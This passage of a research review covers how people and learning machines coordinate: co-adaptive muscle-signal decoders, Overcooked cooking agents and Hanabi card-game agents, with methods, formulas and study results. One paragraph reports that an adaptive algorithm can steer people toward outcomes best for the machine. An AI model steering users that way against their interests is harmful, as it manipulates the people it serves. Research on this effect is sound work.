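With λ = 0.1, the decoder's learning rate can be as high as 0.86 for a user who learns at a rate of 0.2, but it has to stay below 0.28 for a user who learns at 0.8. A decoder that suits one person may therefore learn too fast for another, and Madduri had no way to measure a participant's learning rate in advance.

The slow decoder gave better tracking, which fits the model if the fast decoder exceeded the limit. Participants also seemed to change their behaviour less with the fast decoder, and Madduri suggests that it may have changed too quickly for them to keep up. Noise could be part of the explanation, because the fast decoder relied mostly on the last 20 seconds of data. In an earlier muscle-control study, *Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system*, slow machine adaptation was incomplete, while faster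 adaptation increased errors by amplifying noise. *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning* reports that how fast people learned also depended on the decoder's settings in a harder task that combined tracking with choosing between separate commands.

Waggoner (2026) objects in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that the experiment cannot isolate how the users learned. Madduri estimated each user's rule by fitting a linear relation between what was on the screen and the muscle activity that followed. But the decoder influences what is on the screen, so the fit can change even when the user's rule stays the same. Suppose a user's effort rises by one unit per centimetre of distance to the target, up to 2 cm, and then stays level. A line through zero has a slope of 1 if it is fitted to distances around 1 cm, and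 about 0.5 if it is fitted to distances around 4 cm. A better decoder keeps the cursor closer to the target and so raises the estimated slope, though the user is following the same rule.

Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder, which could separate the user's response from the effect of the changing screen. The objection weakens the claim that a fast decoder held back the users' learning, but it doesn't apply to the improvement from the first half of the session to the second.

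The decoder's settings also affected how hard people worked. A higher penalty on the decoder's effort weakened its output, and participants used more muscle activity but tracked no less accurately. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2025) describes a stronger effect, in which one learning algorithm could steer people to the outcome that was best for the machine, even while they responded optimally to the costs they perceived. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), Sam Burden, one of Madduri's supervisors, suggests using such steering in rehabilitation, where an interface could draw out movements that are hard to ask for. Users would be less likely to welcome it in a product whose maker wants something they don't.

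### What made joint learning feasible

| Experiment | What the machine adjusted | Time with one person | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaidis and Shah | Two tables for a three-screw task | Three training rounds | The person's actions in both jobs |
| Shafti and colleagues | About 1,400 policy weights | 53 minutes at most | Whether the ball reached the hole |
| Madduri | 128 numbers | 16 attempts of 5 minutes | Distance from a known target |

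One person's data is far too little to set the billions of weights in a general-purpose language model, but the model could adjust a few numbers for each user. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, did something similar in the cooking game Overcooked. They prepared several strategies from recordings of human teams, and during play their agent relied more on the strategies that best predicted the person's recent moves. In a study with 125 participants, it improved team performance in two of five kitchens compared with an agent trained with a single human model. The strategies stayed fixed, so this falls well short of joint training.

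Each machine in the table also learned from one person at a time. *Simultaneous Three-Degrees-of-Freedom Prosthetic Control Based on Linear Regression and Closed-Loop Training Protocol* calls such training "personal and non-transferable", because the controller can learn only while that person is taking part. *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (2025) tests a way to share learning between people, using an adapted version of Madduri's task. It compares decoders trained for one person with decoders trained across people, while the participants also adapt. This is a step towards one model with many partners, though the task still only involves controlling a cursor on a screen.

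It also helped that people learn quickly, as a language model's users do. Madduri's participants had 80 minutes, whereas a simulated user in *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* (2026) needed between 162 and 260 million steps to reach 95% of its best performance with a muscle interface.

Of the conditions in these experiments, feedback would be the hardest to reproduce with a chat assistant. Shafti's players repeated the same short task 80 times and knew within seconds whether they had succeeded. Madduri's program had the target's position and used it in every update. Outside the laboratory, an interface lacks that information, because only the user knows where the cursor should go. For most requests, a chat assistant also lacks a direct record of what the user wants, and a fault in its code or advice may not show up for weeks.

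## Overcooked: agents that cook well with themselves and badly with people

In Overcooked, players know at once whether they have succeeded, because each soup they deliver scores 20 points. Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained only with other agents to one trained with a model of human players. They tested the agents first in simulation and then with real people.

### Five kitchens and two clones

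| Kitchen | Layout | What the players have to work out | Recorded games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | How to avoid bumping into each other | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate rooms, one better placed for filling pots and the other for delivering | Who should do which job | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Which way round to walk | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Onions and plates in one room, pots and the serving hatch in the other | How to hand everything over | 12 |
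| Counter Circuit | A loop around a long counter | Whether to carry onions round or pass them across | 15 |

The recordings show pairs of people whom Carroll and colleagues recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each game lasted about 1,200 steps. The researchers discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored below roughly what one person could score alone. The remaining 76 games come to less than four hours of play at 400 steps a minute, the speed used in their later study with people.

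For each kitchen, the researchers cloned the training partner from a random half of the games and the test proxy from the other half. With so little data, the clones could not learn from a full description of the kitchen, so the researchers gave them 64 hand-picked facts, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. When the clones got stuck walking into each other, a fixed rule made them take a random action.

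When paired with themselves, most clones for the first three kitchens scored about as well as an average person. The clones for Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit did much worse. Carroll and colleagues picked test proxies that scored slightly higher than the training clones, because a clone usually plays worse than the people it imitates.

### Scores with a simulated person

One agent trained in self-play. Others trained in a population of three, where every pair practised together and a modified copy of the best agent regularly replaced the worst. The human-aware agent learned to play with the training clone. For comparison, the researchers also tested the clone itself as a player and a "gold standard" agent trained with the test proxy.

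The self-play and population agents scored very well with their usual partners. With the proxy, they struggled to match even the clone, which had never trained for reward. The human-aware agent scored higher than both and came closer to the gold standard. Some drop in score was inevitable because the proxy is less skilled than a fully trained agent. That cannot explain the whole drop, since the gold-standard agent scored far more with the same partner.

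In two kitchens, Carroll and colleagues also tested planners, programs that calculate their moves instead of learning them. One planner worked out the best plan for both players at every step and assumed its partner would follow it. It did better with itself than the self-play agent did, but much worse with the proxy, which moved more slowly than the plan required. A planner that knew exactly how the proxy would act did well. When the planner relied on the training clone instead, small errors in the clone's predictions often trapped the team in a loop, and the team earned little or nothing. The learning agent did much better with the same imperfect model, probably in part because the clone acted with some randomness during the agent's training, while the planning experiment removed all randomness.

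### Why a partner's mistake costs more than an opponent's

In the two small games described at the start, an opponent's blunder raised the agent's reward from an expected 3 to 7, while a partner's mistake lowered it from an expected 8 to 1. The same holds for any game of this kind. Let u(a, h) be the agent's reward when it chooses a and the person then chooses h. In the competitive game, the agent expects the person to choose whatever is worst for it:

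expected reward = max over a of (min over h of u(a, h))

If the person chooses anything else, the agent gets at least this much, so 3 was a floor. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the person to choose whatever is best for both:

expected reward = max over a of (max over h of u(a, h))

Any other choice gives 8 or less, so 8 was the most the team could get, and nothing limits how far below it the team can fall. The agent could try to guarantee a minimum by preparing for the worst possible partner. But in Forced Coordination, a partner who stands still reduces every score to zero, so preparing for the worst gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. To do better, it needs some idea of what people are likely to do.

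Teams of people and self-trained agents had already done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, which seems to count against this argument. Carroll and colleagues reply that those agents may have contributed through individual skill, without coordinating much with their human teammates.

### Sixty people in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of its two rivals in the other two. Overall, it significantly outscored both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, it and its human partners outscored pairs of people. An imitation rarely outperforms the people it copies, so an agent trained as a best response to the clone probably did better than the clone itself would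 have.

The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents, which the proxy could not do. In Coordination Ring, these agents acted as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they waited at one pot while the person filled the other. The human-aware agent used both pots, and it tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

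This comparison with simulation is not exact, because people played with earlier versions of the agents. The researchers improved their training settings after the study and repeated only the simulations. The lead over the self-play agent is also statistically significant only when the analysis leaves out people who did not try to cook (p = 0.06 with their games included).

The clone may also have helped because it was erratic, rather than because it was human-like. An erratic partner leads an agent into more situations, which could make the agent more adaptable. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because population training should also add variety, yet it had not helped, though a population of three offers little variety. They suggested training a single agent to cook in arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Later researchers tried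 more partners and more kitchens.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues did without human data and used a large set of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, with different random seeds, and keep the untrained, half-trained and fully trained copies of each.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game.

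Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise, and the saved copies differ in skill. The partners no longer learn, so only the new agent can adapt.

The less skilled partners turned out to be essential. The table gives average deliveries in games of 540 steps.

| Test partner | All 96 training partners | Only the 32 fully trained ones |
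|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Adding self-play agents helped little beyond 32. Deliveries with the human proxy rose from 8.4 with 4 agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

In the study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population trained together, or an agent trained with a human clone, as in Carroll and colleagues' method (p < 0.001 for each). Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, which is about 67 soups in 20 games, or 3.4 per one-minute game, across all types of agent.

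People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each alternative, though its lead over the clone-trained agent was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used its preferred pot about 55% of the time, close to the 57% for people, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

The study shows that an agent can become a good partner for people without human data, but it doesn't show that human data is of little use. The clone-trained agent had practised with only one imitation of people, built from half of the five games recorded for each kitchen, while its rival had practised with 96 partners. People also preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the jointly trained population (p = 0.003), although teams with either agent delivered about the same number of soups. So practice with even a crude human model may have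 made the agent more pleasant to work with. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining human-like partners with varied ones.

### Half-trained agents and human beginners

Strouse and colleagues meant the early copies to represent less skilled people. *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents* (Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this idea in Overcooked and found that partly trained agents behave very differently from them. An untrained agent acts at random, whereas even the least experienced participants in Strouse and colleagues' study had read the instructions and cooked a practice soup. Their mistakes were more likely to come from hesitating or misjudging what their partner would do than from not knowing the recipe.

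This finding casts more doubt on the explanation for Fictitious Co-Play's success than on the result, since people delivered far more soups with an agent that had practised with the early copies than with one that had not. Partners who act at random create situations that skilled partners rarely do, such as an onion abandoned on a counter or somebody standing in the way for no reason. But they may also teach the agent to rely on itself, because the best response to such a partner is to do most of the work alone.

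*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* points out that the partners in such a pool are also all trained to maximise the game's reward. A person might prefer plating soups to carrying onions, even if this means scoring a few points less. The paper therefore proposes Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which trains some partners with private preferences.

### High scores with little teamwork

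If agents do learn to rely on themselves, a team's score may be a poor measure of how well its members cooperate. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) measured cooperation by counting the times one player's action made a later action by the other possible, such as when one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The handover counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players have not simply passed it back and forth.

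The study tested four agents, all trained with varied artificial partners. One was trained with Fictitious Co-Play, one with Hidden-Utility Self-Play, one with MEP, which rewards the training partners for behaving differently from one another, and one with COLE, another population method. Each agent played with people in Forced Coordination, where every soup needs handovers, and in Counter Circuit, where one player can do everything. The 36 participants were students, five of whom took part in a pilot.

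| Agent | Score (Counter Circuit) | Score (Forced Coordination) | Constructive handovers (Counter Circuit) | Constructive handovers (Forced Coordination) | Ignored offers (Counter Circuit) | Ignored offers (Forced Coordination) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 56.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 | 70% | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 44.1 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 82% | 40% |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 41.1 | 60.6 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 81% | 41% |
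| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 35.3 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 98% | 37% |

An offer is ignored when the person puts an item down where the agent could use it and the agent doesn't take it. In Forced Coordination, teams with more constructive handovers scored higher (a correlation of 0.81). In Counter Circuit, the correlation was only 0.19, so a good score there was weak evidence of this kind of cooperation.

Biswas and colleagues also paired each agent with a scripted partner that kept placing onions on the counter in Counter Circuit. The Fictitious Co-Play and Hidden-Utility agents never took the onions, and their teams scored zero. COLE's team averaged 0.6 constructive handovers per game, compared with 4.4 when both players followed the script.

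The share of ignored offers probably overstates the problem. Even in Forced Coordination, where an agent cannot score without accepting items, nearly 40% of offers were ignored, perhaps because people put down more than the team needed. The increase from that level to between 70% and 98% in Counter Circuit is therefore more informative than the Counter Circuit figures alone. Handovers are also only one form of cooperation, and two cooks who each tend their own pot and keep out of each other's way may work together well without handing anything over.

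Biswas and colleagues then added a second term to the training reward:

new reward = game reward + 0.3 × reward for constructive handovers

During 5 million training steps, handovers increased with all three methods, while the game score stayed about the same. The retrained agents were not tested with people, who might find an agent that constantly offers them onions as tiresome as one that ignores the onions they offer.

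### Many kitchens instead of many partners

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* is based on an experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested, training one agent for arbitrary kitchens. The agent trains only with copies of itself, but the kitchen keeps changing. A program keeps only the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, then puts at least one pot, onion supply, plate supply and serving hatch where a player can reach them. It adds more equipment at random, places the players, and sometimes rotates the kitchen. The program can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, and the researchers excluded the five original ones from training.

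They used a smaller game to show why this might help with new partners. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach different green squares, one above them and one below. If the positions never change, a pair trained in self-play can settle on a private rule, such as red going up and blue going down. If the players and squares start in new places each game, that rule stops working, and who should go where depends more on what both players can see.

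Each step costs 1 point, and each step that both players spend on different green squares earns them 3. In a game of 100 steps, an ideal player that adapts to either choice by its partner loses 3 points on the way and then gains 2 points a step:

(−3 + 97 × 2) / 200 = 0.955 of the maximum

Agents trained with changing positions averaged 0.931 with partners from other training runs, in an arrangement that none of them had seen in training.

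In Overcooked, 80 people tested the method, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. Its agent had trained in many kitchens but never in these two, while the main agents it was compared with had trained in both. It still scored significantly higher with people than the Fictitious Co-Play agent did (p < 0.001). An agent from E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random, scored higher still. People nevertheless preferred the agent trained in many kitchens, rating it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. A version with extra training in the test kitchen received significantly better ratings than E3T (p < 0.01).

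The researchers suggest that the agent's willingness to adapt may have lowered its score, because following a person with a poor plan produces fewer soups. If so, the best-scoring partner may not be the one people like most, and a developer has to decide whether the score or people's preference matters more.

### Making partners take a detour

A method from May 2026 creates variety without changing the kitchen. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalise training partners for getting close to a chosen situation, such as standing at a particular spot in the kitchen. The partners still have to deliver soups, so they learn a different way of doing it. Their reward at each step is

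partner's reward = game reward − α / (distance from the blocked situation + ε)

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With several blocked situations, the penalties add up. The partners know what to avoid, but the main agent does not. It trains for the ordinary reward, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners, so it has to cope with detours that it cannot predict from the kitchen.

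Blocking the only plate supply would produce useless partners. To prevent this, Kang and colleagues estimate how much each block would lower the partners' expected return, ΔV, and choose blocks with probability proportional to e^(−β × ΔV). They raise β from 0 to 1 during training, so every block is equally likely at first. When β reaches 1, a block that lowers the return by 2 points more than another is about one-seventh as likely, since e⁻² ≈ 0.14.

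In Coordination Ring, ordinary self-play agents scored 287 with their own copies and 41 with agents from other runs. Agents trained with blocked partners scored 333 and 316. Forty people then each played a one-minute game with each of seven types of agent in each of the five kitchens, without knowing which type they had. The new agent earned the highest average score in every kitchen, collided least per delivery, and received the best ratings for teamwork.

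| Agent in games with people | Deliveries per game | Items received from the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| E3T | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Kang and colleagues' method | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The last column suggests that the new agent accepts more of what people offer, which Biswas and colleagues found earlier agents did poorly. But these averages include Forced Coordination, where handovers are unavoidable, so they don't show whether the agent also accepts help it doesn't need.

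The reported lead over Fictitious Co-Play is probably too large. Strouse and colleagues trained their agents for a billion steps, but Kang and colleagues allowed only 30 million. Kang and colleagues also saved the partners at 10, 20 and 30 million steps, which left out the untrained copies. In Strouse and colleagues' 2021 study, people delivered an average of 3.4 soups a game across all agents, more than twice the 1.4 that Kang and colleagues report for Fictitious Co-Play. The comparison is rough because the studies differed in game speed, participants and perhaps the way of counting, but the later version may well have been weaker.

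Other rankings changed between studies. When Kang and colleagues paired agents from different runs, those trained in many kitchens did worse than Fictitious Co-Play in four of the five standard kitchens. The study that introduced the many-kitchens method had found them better on average. Kang and colleagues also chose the penalty settings separately for each kitchen by comparing results, which gave their own method an advantage. E3T comes closer to their method, with 2.6 deliveries to its 2.9, and needs neither blocked partners nor a choice of what to block.

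## Hanabi: the conventions people share and self-trained agents lack

Both players in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, so a person can watch an awkward partner and step out of its way. In the card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and rely on their partner's hints to learn what they hold. The rules restrict what partners may tell each other, so experienced players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If partners interpret hints differently, they can lose the game within a few turns.

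### The game and its hints

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so only the partner sees them. Together the players build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by naming a colour or a number and pointing out every matching card in the partner's hand. A hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and a discard returns one. If a player plays a card that fits on no stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25, but under the standard rules it drops to zero if the team loses all its lives.

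A player who hears that one card is green learns only that card's colour. If both partners name a colour only when the card is ready to play, the same hint also means "play this".

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, disagreeing about such a meaning in a small version of the game with a single life. The yellow 1 had already been played, so the second yellow 1 in GPT 5.2's hand, which an earlier hint had marked as a 1, was useless. GPT 5.2 also held a playable red 1 that no hint had marked. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to get its partner to play the newly marked card, but GPT 5.2 took the hint to mean that both cards were playable and chose the older one. Either reading works if both partners use it. GPT 5.2's reading follows Good Touch, a convention common among human players, under which hints mark only cards that the team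 will still play.

Self-play produces much stranger conventions. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with what was then the strongest self-play method for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with each other. One agent hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second.

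People play better with strangers than self-trained agents do. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, observes that people often succeed without first agreeing on a complete policy or a set of conventions.

### Other-Play shuffles the colours

Hanabi's colours are interchangeable. Swapping red and blue throughout the deck would leave the game unchanged, and there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to rename all five. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the return with one particular partner, so it rewards any code that the two players happen to share. Other-Play instead maximises

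average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a renaming of the colours and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy under that renaming. In practice, the training program gives each player its own random renaming in every game. Suppose one agent starts to use "red" for "discard your first card" and "blue" for "play your second card". Its partner sees those hints as "green" and "yellow" in one game and as "blue" and "red" in another, so the code earns nothing. Rules that treat all colours alike still work. So do rules about numbers, which are not interchangeable because the 1s must come first.

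The shuffling therefore leaves room for some private conventions. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Without Other-Play, training self-play agents to also predict whether their own cards are playable raised it to 17.65. Combining the two methods raised it to 22.07, so only part of that improvement came from Other-Play.

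Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without being told how either worked. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = 0.004).

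The averages are higher than they would be under the standard rules, because Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing all three lives. Teams ran out of lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. If those games had counted as zero, the averages could have been at most 13.75 (0.55 × 25) and 3.75 (0.15 × 25), even with a perfect score of 25 in every other game.

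The self-play agent in this test had also averaged 20.99 when paired with agents trained from other seeds. It had therefore passed cross-play between seeds, a check that is easy to run, but people still did badly with it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Other-Play, since Hu and colleagues downloaded the self-play agent from an earlier project and trained the Other-Play agent themselves with a different set-up.

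*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) included an Other-Play agent in its comparisons as an agent known for high scores with other AI agents but poor ratings from people. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), people still considered agents with hand-written rules better teammates, although learning agents scored slightly higher.

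### Off-Belief Learning limits what a hint can mean

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it blocks only conventions that break them. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) first removes all conventions, then lets some back in. The method trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy, π₀, had made them, while expecting both players to follow a new policy, π₁, from then on. At the first level, π₀ chooses moves at random.

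The effect follows from the rule for updating a belief:

probability of a hand after a hint ∝ probability before the hint × probability that π₀ gives this hint for that hand

Suppose a player has learned that a card is green, and a count of the visible cards puts the chance that it is playable at 0.3. A random player would have hinted green just as readily if the card were unplayable, so the chance stays at 0.3. If the partner gives this hint for 60% of playable cards and only 10% of unplayable ones, the chance rises to

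0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

Level 2 makes inferences of this second kind because it uses the trained level-1 policy as π₀. Each later level likewise uses the policy from the level below it, so separate training runs should reach the same conventions.

An agent given these beliefs only as extra information could still ignore them and learn a private code, so training computes the reward from an imagined game. A separate network proposes a hand that fits the known facts, with probabilities calculated as if π₀ had made every past move. The program tries an action with that hand, simulates the partner's reply under the current policy, and uses the resulting points to update the agent. If the real partner hinted green as a code for "playable", the imagined green cards are still playable only as often as they would be if π₀ had given the hint, so following the code earns no extra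 points.

A small game shows why the past and the future need different treatment. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or stop and take 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess and take 0.5 points.

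Self-play pairs agree on a lamp code and earn 10 points, but half of the pairs use the opposite code, so agents from different pairs often lose 10 when they play together. Off-Belief Learning gives the lamp no meaning because it interprets Alice's past actions as if she had chosen them at random, and a random Alice would switch the lamp on for either pet. Removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5 points with any sensible Bob, and agents from every training run choose it. An agent that expected Bob to act at random in future would take the 1 point and end the game, since a random Bob would not act on what he saw.

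Hu and colleagues tested their Hanabi agents with a clone trained on human games from the website Board Game Arena. The table gives average scores.

| Agent | With its own copies | With agents from other runs | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

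Agents can thus score nearly 21 points with almost no conventions, and the higher levels add about three more. But the conventions at those levels suit some partners better than others. The average score rose from 18.74 at level 2 to 21.78 at level 4 with an agent that relied on colour hints, but fell from 15.99 to 14.46 with one that relied on number hints. The 2021 study included no human players, so the last column shows only how well the agents worked with an imitation of human players.

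### A penalty for moves people rarely make

An agent can learn people's conventions directly from enough records of human play. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate human players using about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena. The model correctly predicted 64% of moves in games left out of its training data.

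An agent trained as a best response to this clone averaged 23.19 points with it, while the clone averaged 19.72 with copies of itself. Hu and colleagues took the high score as a sign of overfitting. The clone has hardly any examples of how people respond to moves they rarely make, so its reactions to those moves are close to arbitrary. The agent may find an odd move that happens to make the clone do something useful but would only confuse a person.

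To discourage this, they trained a second agent to choose the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ × log π_clone(a)

Q(a) is the number of further points the agent expects after move a, and π_clone(a) is the probability that the cloned policy makes that move. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so unusual moves lose value, and λ controls how much.

Suppose the best human-like move is worth 20.1 points and the clone makes it half the time, while an odd move is worth 20.3 and the clone makes it once in a thousand. With λ = 0.1, the value Hu and colleagues used at this stage, the scores are

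20.1 + 0.1 × log 0.5 ≈ 20.03

20.3 + 0.1 × log 0.001 ≈ 19.61

and the agent makes the ordinary move. The odd move would have to be worth more than 0.62 points extra before the agent chose it.

The complete method uses the penalty at three stages. First, the clone looks ahead before each move, with different values of λ, to produce human-like training partners of different strengths. The agent then learns to play with these partners. During real games, the agent simulates up to 5,000 continuations before each move, mainly to avoid disasters in situations that training did not cover.

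### Better than experts with strangers, but not with other experts

For the first test, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 people through forums, social media and chat groups. Each person played three games in random order, one with a human expert, one with the plain best response to the clone and one with the penalised agent. Each expert had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Random usernames and pauses before the agents' moves hid which partners were human. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

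| People tested | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the penalised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 2 newcomers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents scored higher than the human experts overall, but lower than the experts did when the other player was an expert. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts understand each other because their community shares a few well-known sets of conventions. The same conventions may hurt them with a beginner, who takes a clever hint literally or doesn't know what to do with it. The agents also learned from a website with fewer experts among its players.

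The penalised agent's overall lead of 2.6 points over the experts is less certain than it looks from the averages. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 1.9 points on that difference if the scores are independent. The same people played with both partners, so a paired comparison might give a clearer result, but the study doesn't report one. The study also doesn't show that the penalty helped with strangers, because the plain best response did almost as well.

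That agent scored 16.7 points with people and 23.2 with its clone. The drop illustrates the simulation gap, the difference between how simulated partners and real people behave. Some of the drop may come from the number of beginners in the test.

In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 21.2 points with the plain best response and 22.2 with the penalised agent, and got perfect scores in 23% and 32% of games respectively. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). Hu and colleagues could not afford to test the parts of their method separately, so even a significant difference would not have shown which part caused it.

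The experts scored higher with each agent than the 14 experts in the first test had. Repeated games gave them a chance to learn how their partners played, but the sessions and incentives were also different.

### A challenge with artificial people

Hu and colleagues had to recruit players, pay experts and match everybody anonymously, which limited the first test to 56 games with each kind of partner. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge gives researchers 1,000 games with human proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues built the proxies from 147,621 games on the website hanab.live, 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three. They released 3,079 of the games for other researchers to train on. They keep the rest private and run the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train an agent to beat the test.

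When Dizdarević and colleagues refined their clones into proxies, they used a penalty of a different form from the one above:

penalty = sum over moves of π_clone(a) × log(π_clone(a) / π_proxy(a))

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose the clone makes one move 80% of the time and another 20%. A proxy that splits them evenly has a penalty of 0.19, while one that makes the first move 99% of the time has a penalty of 0.43. The penalty therefore discourages a proxy from dropping moves that people make.

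Refinement almost eliminated games with a score of zero. The two-player clones had scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with their own copies, compared with at most 0.1% for the proxies. The proxies still predicted the recorded player's next move 63% of the time, a few percentage points less often than the clones. They gave hints about as often as the people in the records and had about as much information about the cards they played.

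These checks compare the proxies with recordings. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between proxies and real people to future work, so nobody has yet established that a high score with a proxy predicts a high score with a person. The main two-player results were:

| Agent | Human games used | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
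| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Clone refined with the penalty | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

With the full collection of games, a best response to a clone scored 22.59, nearly the 22.76 that the proxies themselves achieved. But the clone was built from the same records as the test partners, so the agent had practised with a partner unusually similar to them. The more useful result for a developer with few recordings is that Off-Belief Learning did better with no human data than any of the methods did with 1,858 games.

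Fictitious Co-Play, which worked well with people in Overcooked, fell far behind here despite training with 144 partners. Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one such agent, so chance may partly explain the result. Other-Play's median is five points above its mean, probably because a minority of games ended with a score of zero.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, was also tested in 100 games. It averaged 5.43 points when the prompt only described the game and 9.91 when the prompt also explained the website's conventions. In three-player games, it averaged 14.62 with the explanation. This was the best result of any agent limited to the released data, though the Off-Belief agent was not available for three-player games. Written conventions can also be given to coding agents, which write a program to play the game.

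### Measuring the convention gap

Scores show that partners failed to coordinate without showing how. In September 2026, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, introduced a measure that looks at each card played. It asks how often the card should have failed if hints meant only what they literally say, and how often it did fail:

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

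In their example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and that its number is between 2 and 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, 3 and 4 and the blue 3 in the partner's hand or the discard pile. The remaining possibilities are:

| Possible card | Copies not yet seen | Playable now |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4 and red 5 | 1 of each | No |
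| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

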